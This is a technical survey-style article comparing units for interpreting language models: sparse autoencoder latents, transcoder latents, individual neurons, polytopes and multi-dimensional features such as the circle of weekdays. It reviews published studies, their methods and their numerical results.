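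*A is for Absorption* (2024) documented this in Gemma 2 2B. A latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word carried the information instead. Removing the latent for "short" greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. Adjusting the SAE's settings helped only partly, and none of the SAEs tested matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. A label based on a latent's strongest activations would be right about the words it covers but would not reveal the exceptions.

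Later designs reduce the problem. Matryoshka SAEs make the first part of the list of latents reconstruct the activations by itself, so general latents can't rely on specialized ones. On the first-letter task, this cut the measured absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. Another approach, from 2026, splits the model's weights into components instead of its activations into directions. In a small language model, about 6,500 to 7,000 components stayed in use when researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight, which suggests less splitting.

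### Different runs find different directions

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the directions overlapped by at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 30 percent of their latents when trained with 131,072 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent when trained with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

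Latents found in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some found in only one run also had accurate labels. Each run therefore misses some interpretable directions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

How much SAEs agree depends on the method. SAEs with the older ReLU design agreed more, and in an earlier comparison of two small SAEs with 3,072 latents each, 94 percent of latents had a close match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the latents that change from run to run matter less. In its experiments, the stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface details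 of the text.

They also found that the unstable directions together covered much the same low-dimensional spaces in each run. Two SAEs can divide the same plane along different axes, as the aligned and rotated codes did for friendliness and formality. This makes the disagreement less serious for the layer as a whole, but someone who labels an unstable direction still can't expect to find it in another SAE.

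### SAEs against simple probes

If SAEs find the features a model uses, their latents should be useful for detecting things. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They picked the latents that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, fitted a probe to them, and compared it with ordinary probes fitted directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

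The SAE probes beat the ordinary ones on 2.2 percent of the tasks. On average, they did not help when there were few examples, one answer was much rarer than the other, some labels were wrong, or the test examples differed from the training examples. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French translation.

When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, they won 19.6 percent of the time against ordinary probes that used only the last token. Their share of wins fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens.

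Kantamneni and colleagues call this one data point on the usefulness of SAEs and don't reject the method. They note that even a perfect set of features might help only slightly on tasks where ordinary probes already do well. SAEs also led them to unexpected problems in two datasets. One latent didn't match many of the labels in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Another latent responded to punctuation, which revealed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Ordinary probes could also have exposed both problems, but the researchers noticed them through the SAE latents.

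Results on controlling a model are similarly mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test in which researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A simple difference between averages scored 84.5 in the residual stream and 42.3 when computed from SAE latents. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. When researchers can already name a feature and have examples of it, the evidence favours simple methods. The case for SAEs is stronger in exploration, where nobody knows in advance which features to look for.

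### Random directions can score well

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the usual tests can show that an SAE has learned anything. They trained some SAEs on Gemma 2 2B normally, and others with each direction constrained to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Test | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random start |
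|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting from a label whether a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Even with this restriction, training could turn each direction a long way towards a feature. A direction that overlaps by 0.8 with its starting point can still overlap by 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02.

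A version with completely fixed random directions is a stricter test. It explained only 58 percent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts. But at one of the sparsity levels tested, it still matched the normal SAE at detecting concepts with a single latent. With 73,728 latents, some will track almost any concept by chance. The encoder was also trained normally, so the latents weren't entirely random.

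Korznikov and colleagues also generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. Nearly all the directions they found belonged to the most common features. The fourth, TopK, found 43 percent, and 99.9 percent when all features were equally common. The directions are so crowded that random interference is typically nearly half as strong as a feature with value 1, but TopK's success shows that they can be found.

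The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs. Other tests do detect learning. In the GPT-2 small task about who receives something, SAEs with fixed random directions did much worse than normal ones. In a model trained on chess games, the best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a model with random weights and 0.98 for linear probes. So the SAEs had found some, but not all, of the model's information about the board.

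### A longer list than the neurons

Using learned directions doesn't shorten the list of labels someone has to read. The table is based on a cost of 4.6 cents per label, which is what Transluce paid to label neurons, and a reading speed of one label a minute without breaks.

| What to label | Number | Cost | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | $660 | 10 days |
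| Latents for one MLP block of Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | $6,000 | 91 days |
| Working latents in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet | about 12 million | $550,000 | 23 years |
| Latents needed for concepts found once in a billion tokens | about 1 billion | $46 million | 1,900 years |

The third row counts only latents that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, which excludes 65 percent of that SAE's latents. The figure of twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from this row, so it is a count of working latents and depends on the size of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found that even this SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how common it was in the training text. The last row follows from their estimate that an SAE needs about a billion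 working latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Finding the directions also costs money, whereas the neurons come with the model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 models, took over 20 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. Checking the labels thoroughly can cost even more. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that having a large language model predict the activations of 100,000 latents over a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

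As with neurons, the amount of work doesn't depend on the number of possible combinations. The practical advantage of directions is that fewer are active at once, so a reader has fewer labels to consider. In Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, fewer than 300 directions are active on an average token, while Llama 3.1 8B needs about 6,900 neurons per layer to keep 99 percent of its performance. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the 300 directions leave up to a third of the variance unexplained.

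## Do learned directions beat neurons when both are tested on the same terms?

Until 2025, comparisons between learned directions and single neurons mostly favoured the directions, including those by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda gave a common reason for not building circuits out of neurons. They wrote that an interpretable feature typically combines very many neurons, so a circuit listing them all would be too large to analyse.

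Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested neurons more directly. They compared transcoders with the model's own neurons as sparse, readable replacements for the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model. They made the neurons sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero, and tried a range of thresholds. Both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders beat the neurons by a wide margin in sparsity, in how accurately they reproduced the blocks' outputs, and in how well a language model could interpret them.

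The test put neurons at a disadvantage, though, because the transcoders had been trained to work with few active units, while the model had not been trained to work with most of its neurons silenced. Researchers can also trace which neurons contribute to an answer without silencing any. Arora and colleagues object that the 2025 study left out this simpler comparison. Ameisen and colleagues themselves expected graphs of raw neurons to give "plenty of interesting insights".

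### How many neurons does one behaviour need?

Arora and colleagues ran the missing comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using a standard test of grammar. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" after "The parent". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

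They measured the model's preference, m, as its score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To estimate how much a neuron contributes, they compared its activation v in one sentence with its activation v′ in the paired sentence:

contribution = (v − v′) × (slope of m with respect to v)

They averaged this over the training pairs and kept the k neurons with the highest values as the circuit. On the test sentences, they fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and let the rest of the model run as usual. Two numbers describe the result:

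faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with everything except the circuit active − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the preference when all the neurons are at their averages. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and m₀ is 0. If m is 3.6 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 0.9. If m is 0.4 with everything except the circuit active, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Despite the name, its completeness is 0, because nothing outside the circuit supports the behaviour.

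Circuits of MLP activations, which are the neurons, were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, the baseline in earlier work. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because, of the two, only the neurons are a privileged basis. Circuits of SAE latents were still somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits.

A better way of estimating the slope closed that gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between v′ and v (ten in this study) and can be noisy in deep models. The newer method, RelP, computes the slope only once, in a simplified copy of the model where the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and the factor σ(*g*) in each gated neuron stay fixed at their values for that input.

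A gated neuron's activation is then a constant times *g* × *u*. Raising the whole input by 1 percent raises both *g* and *u* by 1 percent, so their product rises by about 2 percent. This would count the contribution twice, so RelP halves the slope there. With this method, circuits of about 200 neurons had almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and they were as small as circuits made of SAE latents.

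The same neuron at two different tokens counts as two of these 200. This model has about 2.3 million neuron-token pairs for a five-token sentence, so the circuit contains about one in 11,000 of them. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits of neurons were again far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and performed about as well as SAEs. Quadrupling the number of SAE latents for the 2B model made little difference.

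Many neurons in these circuits had a recognizable role in grammar. At the subject noun, the most important neurons were in the middle layers and tended to represent whether the noun was singular or plural. Just before the verb, the most important neurons were in the last layers and related to the verb's form. The automatic labels did not always describe these roles. Arora and colleagues found that neuron 4140 in layer 17 activates on plural nouns in several languages, but Transluce's label for its positive activations begins "words indicating qualities or categories".

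The list of neurons is short, but Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, to reach a faithfulness above 80 percent. Subject-verb agreement is also a common, simple pattern that a model might well devote neurons to, so the result is weak evidence about rarer features.

### From Dallas to Austin

Their second test required two steps of reasoning. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can go from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues looked for them in the neurons of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

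They first excluded 12 neurons that were active in every task and at many tokens. Their method then found 257 neurons that each contributed at least half a percent of the total score of the model's top five next tokens. They used Transluce's labels to pick out 23 neurons and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups from the Claude study.

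To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions are better evidence than the labels, because the person who chose the 23 neurons knew which groups to expect. The other 234 neurons remain largely unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe them.

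Circuits of neurons can also help change a model's behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B expresses distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They traced the behaviour to neurons and had a language model select 41 that seemed relevant. Multiplying these neurons' output weights by −4 reduced the share of conversations with marked distress from 66 to 31 percent, while scores on two general tests stayed the same.

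### Neurons on the tests designed for SAEs

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) evaluated neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. They tested all the neurons in a layer, and a sparse version that keeps only the ten largest activations for each token. The table shows some of their results for a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is for a layer with random weights.

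| Test | SAE | All neurons | Ten largest activations | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a label whether a unit is active | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Detecting a property with a few units | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Separating two correlated properties | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.594 | 1.000 | 0.238 | 1.000 |

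When only the ten largest activations were kept, labels predicted neuron activations almost as well as they predicted those of SAE latents. But those ten explain less than a quarter of the variance in the block's output, so a reader who looked only at them would understand the neurons better but see less of what the layer does. The neurons' near-zero absorption may be only weak evidence in their favor, because random weights did almost as well. Random weights also came close to the SAE at detecting properties.

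The SAE beat neurons by the widest margin at separating correlated properties, such as a person's gender and profession, where neurons did no better than random weights. Ye and colleagues found this score highly unstable and treat it as supplementary. They conclude that SAEs have only a slight advantage, but the random baseline suggests that several of these tests can't distinguish good units from mediocre ones.

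One of the researchers also judged 200 units from Gemma 2 2B, without knowing where they came from, by reading the ten texts that most activated each unit.

| Units (50 of each) | Concept | Surface pattern | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten largest activations | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 9 | 6 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 11 | 16 | 23 |

Neurons and SAE latents did about equally well, and most units of both kinds had no clear pattern. More of the transcoder latents were interpretable, mainly because more responded to surface patterns such as a particular word. With one judge and 50 units of each kind, small differences in the table could be due to chance.

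Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a larger comparison with the 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used to test SAEs. They counted each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. This makes sense for gated neurons, because the two signs correspond to different directions in the input. When *g* and *u* are about equally large, a strongly active neuron responds most to the sum of its two lists of input weights if its activation is positive, and to their difference if its activation is negative.

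They then fitted a probe to the single best unit for each task. A probe's score is the chance that it gives a random "yes" example a higher value than a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best neuron averaged 0.883 and the best transcoder latent 0.843. The neuron scored higher on 79 tasks, lower on 15 and tied on 19. Neurons also averaged higher in all eight other pairings of a model and a transcoder, and when the probes could use 4 or 16 units.

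### Copying a block and replacing it

Shabalin and Piotrowski also returned to the task on which transcoders had outperformed neurons in 2025. They distinguished reconstruction, which means copying an MLP block's outputs, from replacement, which means preserving the whole model's predictions when the copies are used in place of the originals. People often treat these two goals as one.

At first, the neurons again did badly at both. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the largest activations gave copies with an error larger than the total variance, so always outputting the block's average would have been more accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map per layer to correct the outputs of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although their copies of the blocks' outputs were still less accurate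 than the transcoders' copies. The same happened in other models.

They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to copy does not affect the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but the comparison now favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained directly to preserve the model's predictions and the transcoders received no such correction.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

While comparing circuits of neurons with circuits of transcoder latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that the same units seemed to appear in both. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder weights overlap by more than 0.6 with the direction that one neuron responds to, and its output direction overlaps by more than 0.6 with the same neuron's output weights. In some analyses, they required 0.7.

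They found such latents in all 13 public transcoders they examined, for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The table shows the results for four transcoders of equal size, each at a layer two-thirds of the way through a Gemma 3 model.

| Model | Share of latents that are neuron features | Share of activations that come from them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
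| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of the latents but are active more than ten times as often as the others on average. Their share of the latents grows with model size because larger models have more neurons per layer, while these transcoders all have 262,000 latents. Their share of activations depends on the layer and the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of the layers, it is 43 to 55 percent for the same four transcoders and no longer rises steadily with model size. For Qwen 3 1.7B it is only 14 percent.

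Even when researchers train a transcoder to find better units than neurons, many of the features it learns in later layers are inexact copies of individual neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical copy was active about a third as often as its neuron, so it may have a narrower meaning.

The remaining latents could still be real features that the model spreads over several neurons. Ye and colleagues found that 66 percent of the latents in a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B had no neuron with a similar output direction. In a sample of these, 28 percent represented a concept. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split mixed neurons into simpler parts or had produced features the model does not have.

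Shabalin and Piotrowski present some evidence for the second possibility. They measured how slight changes to an MLP block's inputs affect each of its outputs, and compared this with the same measurement for the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and the other latents together scored about 0.05.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million latents, only 22,000 appeared in both, and 10,500 of these were neuron features.

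This second result depends on the type of transcoder. The figures are for the TopK design. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents had about 67,000 that also appeared in a second run, but it had only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable latents did not match any neuron. These latents, which Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain, weaken their suggestion that neurons may be the only consistent structure transcoders learn.

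An arithmetic example is similarly mixed. Feucht and others had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting these to zero reduced accuracy from about 94 to 24 percent. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of the output. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6 percent.

Of the 87 latents, 63 closely matched one of the neurons, and removing only these reduced accuracy to 75.2 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy far more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may act as a partial backup, although Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of training.

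### Where neurons lose

The evidence for neurons is weaker in the first layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski built circuits from nine transcoders and counted the neuron features in those circuits. Neuron features never exceeded 33 percent of the circuit's latents in the first third of the layers, but made up about 40 percent or more in the last third, and up to 77 percent in Gemma 3 27B. This fits the earlier finding by Gurnee and colleagues that many neurons in early layers respond to large collections of unrelated phrases.

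Neurons also do worse when they are only weakly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and asked which unit a new excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well for neurons as for transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons when they came from the whole range.

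Neurons lose most clearly to learned directions on two-word phrases such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of these phrases in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they picked the unit that best distinguished it from cases where only one of the two words appeared in its place, then checked whether the phrase was in the text that activated that unit most strongly. It was for 75.6 percent of the phrases when the units were transcoder latents and 0.0 percent when they were neurons.

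The neurons still contained the information. A probe using eight neurons from one layer could identify the phrases almost perfectly, with average scores between 0.98 and 0.99. But no single neuron was dedicated to a phrase, so someone labelling neurons from their strongest activations would not find the phrases.

The size of the gap also depends on the transcoder and the model. In Qwen 3 4B, the best transcoder matched only 21.7 percent of the phrases, another of the same size matched 2.6 percent, and the neurons matched 0.6 percent. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons in the experts matched 20.1 percent without any transcoder. The test covered only early layers, so it can't show whether neurons would do equally badly on phrases in later layers.

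Transcoders can sometimes separate meanings that neurons mix together. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons that also respond to other things are active in layer 22. No neuron in that layer is dedicated to the colour, but some transcoder latents combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red.

Cross-layer transcoders can also shorten an explanation. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven steps through latents that all represented the city, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in the first layer. Neurons can't be combined this way, since each one writes its output in its own layer. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that the shorter path may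 not be the one the model uses.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the following choices.

| Choice | Better for neurons | Better for learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Second half of the model | First layers |
| Numbers that stand for "neurons" | MLP activations | MLP outputs |
| Inactive neurons | Fixed at their averages, or corrected for | Set to zero with no correction |
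| Attribution method | RelP | Integrated gradients |
| Activations examined | The strongest | The whole range |
| Measure of success | Preserving the model's predictions | Copying a block's output |
| Features tested | Broad properties of a text | Specific phrases |

These choices explain how Ameisen et al. and Arora et al. could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Ameisen et al. wanted units that could replace the MLP blocks, while Arora et al. wanted to find the units behind one behaviour. The threshold may have mattered too. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron activations in Qwen 3 grow about tenfold from the early to the late layers. In such a model, a single threshold would remove too many neurons in the early layers or too few in the late ones.

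The models also differ. Bricken and colleagues studied a small one-layer model, while the recent tests used gated neurons in models with 16 to 62 layers. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons let a model represent more features while keeping few neurons active, but nobody has tested this by training otherwise identical models with and without gates.

### Can neuron-by-neuron reading scale?

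The evidence shows that a circuit of neurons can be a manageable size for a single behaviour in later layers. Reading the labels of all 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit, at one per minute, would take a little over four hours. That is slow, but learned directions have much the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues report that their graphs often contain hundreds of latents and tens of thousands of connections, even after they remove the less important ones.

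In larger models, neurons could even be cheaper to use than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the layer has neurons. For Kimi K3, that would mean about 11 million latents in each expert layer and a billion in all. Labelling them at Transluce's price would cost about $47 million, plus the cost of training the transcoders, compared with $11.7 million for labelling the neurons. Whether the neurons in such a model would be easy to interpret is less certain, because the published results on mixtures of experts are still preliminary.

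The claim is more convincing for specific features, if we count phrases instead of activation patterns. In a sample of a billion tokens, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 30.9 million different two-word phrases, of which more than 11,000 occurred at least 3,000 times. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer and about 348,000 in all. That is enough for each common phrase to have its own neuron if the phrases are spread over several layers, but not enough for all 30.9 million. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model represents such phrases as separate features, even where a transcoder has a latent for them.

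## When is a single direction not enough either?

A single direction is not enough for a feature whose value takes more than one number to describe, such as a position in a cycle. It can also fail if later layers treat the same direction differently depending on which neurons are on. Researchers have therefore proposed other units: regions of the activation space, planes and curves, sets of neurons, and pieces of the weights. Like neurons and directions, these units are useful only if a manageable number of them can explain combinations that nobody has seen.

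### Groups of similar patterns

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, object that describing features as directions leaves out the effect of the nonlinearity. Suppose a feature has the value h, and two neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(h) and ReLU(3h − 6). Their outputs are 1 and 0 when h is 1, and 3 and 3 when h is 3. The feature's direction is the same in both cases, but the next layer's activation vector points in a different direction. In one of the paper's examples, scaling up an image classifier's activations for a photograph of a cougar changed its answer to "cheetah". A direction may therefore keep its meaning only within a certain range of sizes, which can't be determined from the direction alone.

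Black and colleagues base their alternative unit on the activation regions that Hanin and Rolnick counted, and call these regions polytopes. Within one region, a ReLU network computes a fixed weighted sum plus a constant, so the problem does not arise there. Each region has a code, the on-off pattern of all the neurons in one or more consecutive layers.

There are far too many regions to interpret one at a time, so Black and colleagues group them. Two regions that share a boundary have codes that differ in a single neuron, and the network usually transforms inputs in both regions in nearly the same way. The transformations should differ more as more neurons differ. In this approach, a feature is a group of regions with similar codes, and researchers can look for these groups by clustering the codes that occur in practice.

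This worked to some extent in GPT-2 small. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. But in the same experiments, Black and colleagues used a standard method to extract 64 directions from one layer's activations, and most also seemed to have a single meaning, even though they crossed many regions.

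Two further predictions had mixed results. If boundaries separate meanings, they should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they were slightly denser, and the difference grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. Boundaries should also be dense wherever scaling an activation vector changes the predicted class. Instead, they were densest about halfway between the vector and zero, and scaling the vector up changed the class where there were few boundaries.

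The scaling argument is also weaker for models such as Llama, which rescale each block's input to a standard length. Tripling the whole vector doesn't change what the block computes, although tripling only one feature still does.

Grouping still leaves a combinatorial problem. Clustering puts each token in at most one group, but a token can have many features at once. If every combination of features needs its own group, each additional feature doubles the number of groups. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not yet yield features that people can understand independently, and they are unsure whether its benefits justify the added difficulty.

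### Days of the week on a circle

A different objection accepts directions but argues that some features need several of them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees, each following day is about 51 degrees further on, and each day has two coordinates:

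Monday (1, 0), Tuesday (0.62, 0.78), Sunday (0.62, −0.78).

Projecting onto the first axis gives the same value for Tuesday and Sunday. Some other direction could give all seven days different values, but a line has two ends, so it can't place every day next to both of its neighbours.

Any two separate features span a plane, so spreading over two dimensions is not enough to make something a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and breeds of dog could be parts that never occur together. The circle does not split either way. If the first coordinate is 0.62, for example, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78.

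Real activations satisfy such a definition only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely they fit it. They sorted the latents of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by these scores. The days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the 20th century 15th, and the months 28th. They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

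They then tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation vector to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. So the plane of the circle contains the information the model uses about the day.

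But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B gets the answer by ordinary addition, not by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from such a question into an unrelated addition problem, the model answered 14 or, oddly, 114. This worked in more than 60 percent of cases, and the model never answered with a month.

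The 28 neurons in layer 18 that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared with transcoder latents do this addition. They form groups, each of which computes the sum's remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. For the sum 14, these remainders are 0, 4 and 4. Each group represents its remainder as a position on a circle, so the model calculates with circles, but not with the 12-month circle. Removing the two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums made the model more likely to give a neighbouring month. When Feucht and colleagues removed every neuron in the layer except these 28, accuracy on addition fell only from 95 to 86 percent.

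The list of 28 neurons and the circles are therefore two descriptions of the same mechanism. The list identifies which neurons carry out the computation, and the circles explain how their outputs combine.

### A curve or seven points?

If the days of the week lie on a circle, the points between them might also mean something. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activation vectors for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations along the curve, the model's answer changed from one day to the next in calendar order. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two days, the answer jumped between days that were not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

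Distances between activations also correlated better with differences between the model's outputs when measured along the curve than in a straight line. For questions about people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 along the curve and 0.36 in a straight line. For days of the week, they were 0.99 and 0.89. This is the best evidence that curves matter for controlling a model, since the usual method moves activations in a straight line by adding multiples of one fixed direction.

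Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the days are nevertheless closer to seven separate points. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened in layer 28 of 32, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues instead moved the activations along the curve in layer 2, and found that the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

They also looked for anything that the points between days might represent:

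- **Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the activations towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases like "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large change in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.
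- **Uncertainty.** Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activations towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days.
- **Ordinary text.** In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the activations for each day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After correcting for this, the activations formed seven clusters.

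So seven directions, one per day, might be enough to read which day a text mentions, while the circle describes how those directions are arranged. The same may not hold for features that vary continuously, such as colour. Gupta and colleagues also note that the output words for the days account for much, but not all, of the step-like pattern.

### Counting characters along a curve

The strongest case for curves involves a quantity with many possible values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains and determine whether the next word fits.

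The average activation vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95 percent of their variation. A single direction therefore doesn't fully describe how the model represents the count, even though it explains 98.5 percent of the count's variance.

A simplified example with two dimensions shows why a bent curve is useful. Suppose that both the character count c and the line width w are positions on a circle, with two degrees per character. An attention head can rotate the position for c by 16 degrees and then multiply matching coordinates and add up the products. The result is

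cos(2° × (w − c − 8)),

which is largest when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the line width. If c and w were each stored along a single direction, the head would get a multiple of c × w, which keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak near its end. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads in Claude that make such comparisons, each with a different offset. Together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one of them could.

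Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other predictions. In a text where the next word was "aluminum", changing only the stored count changed whether the model started a new line.

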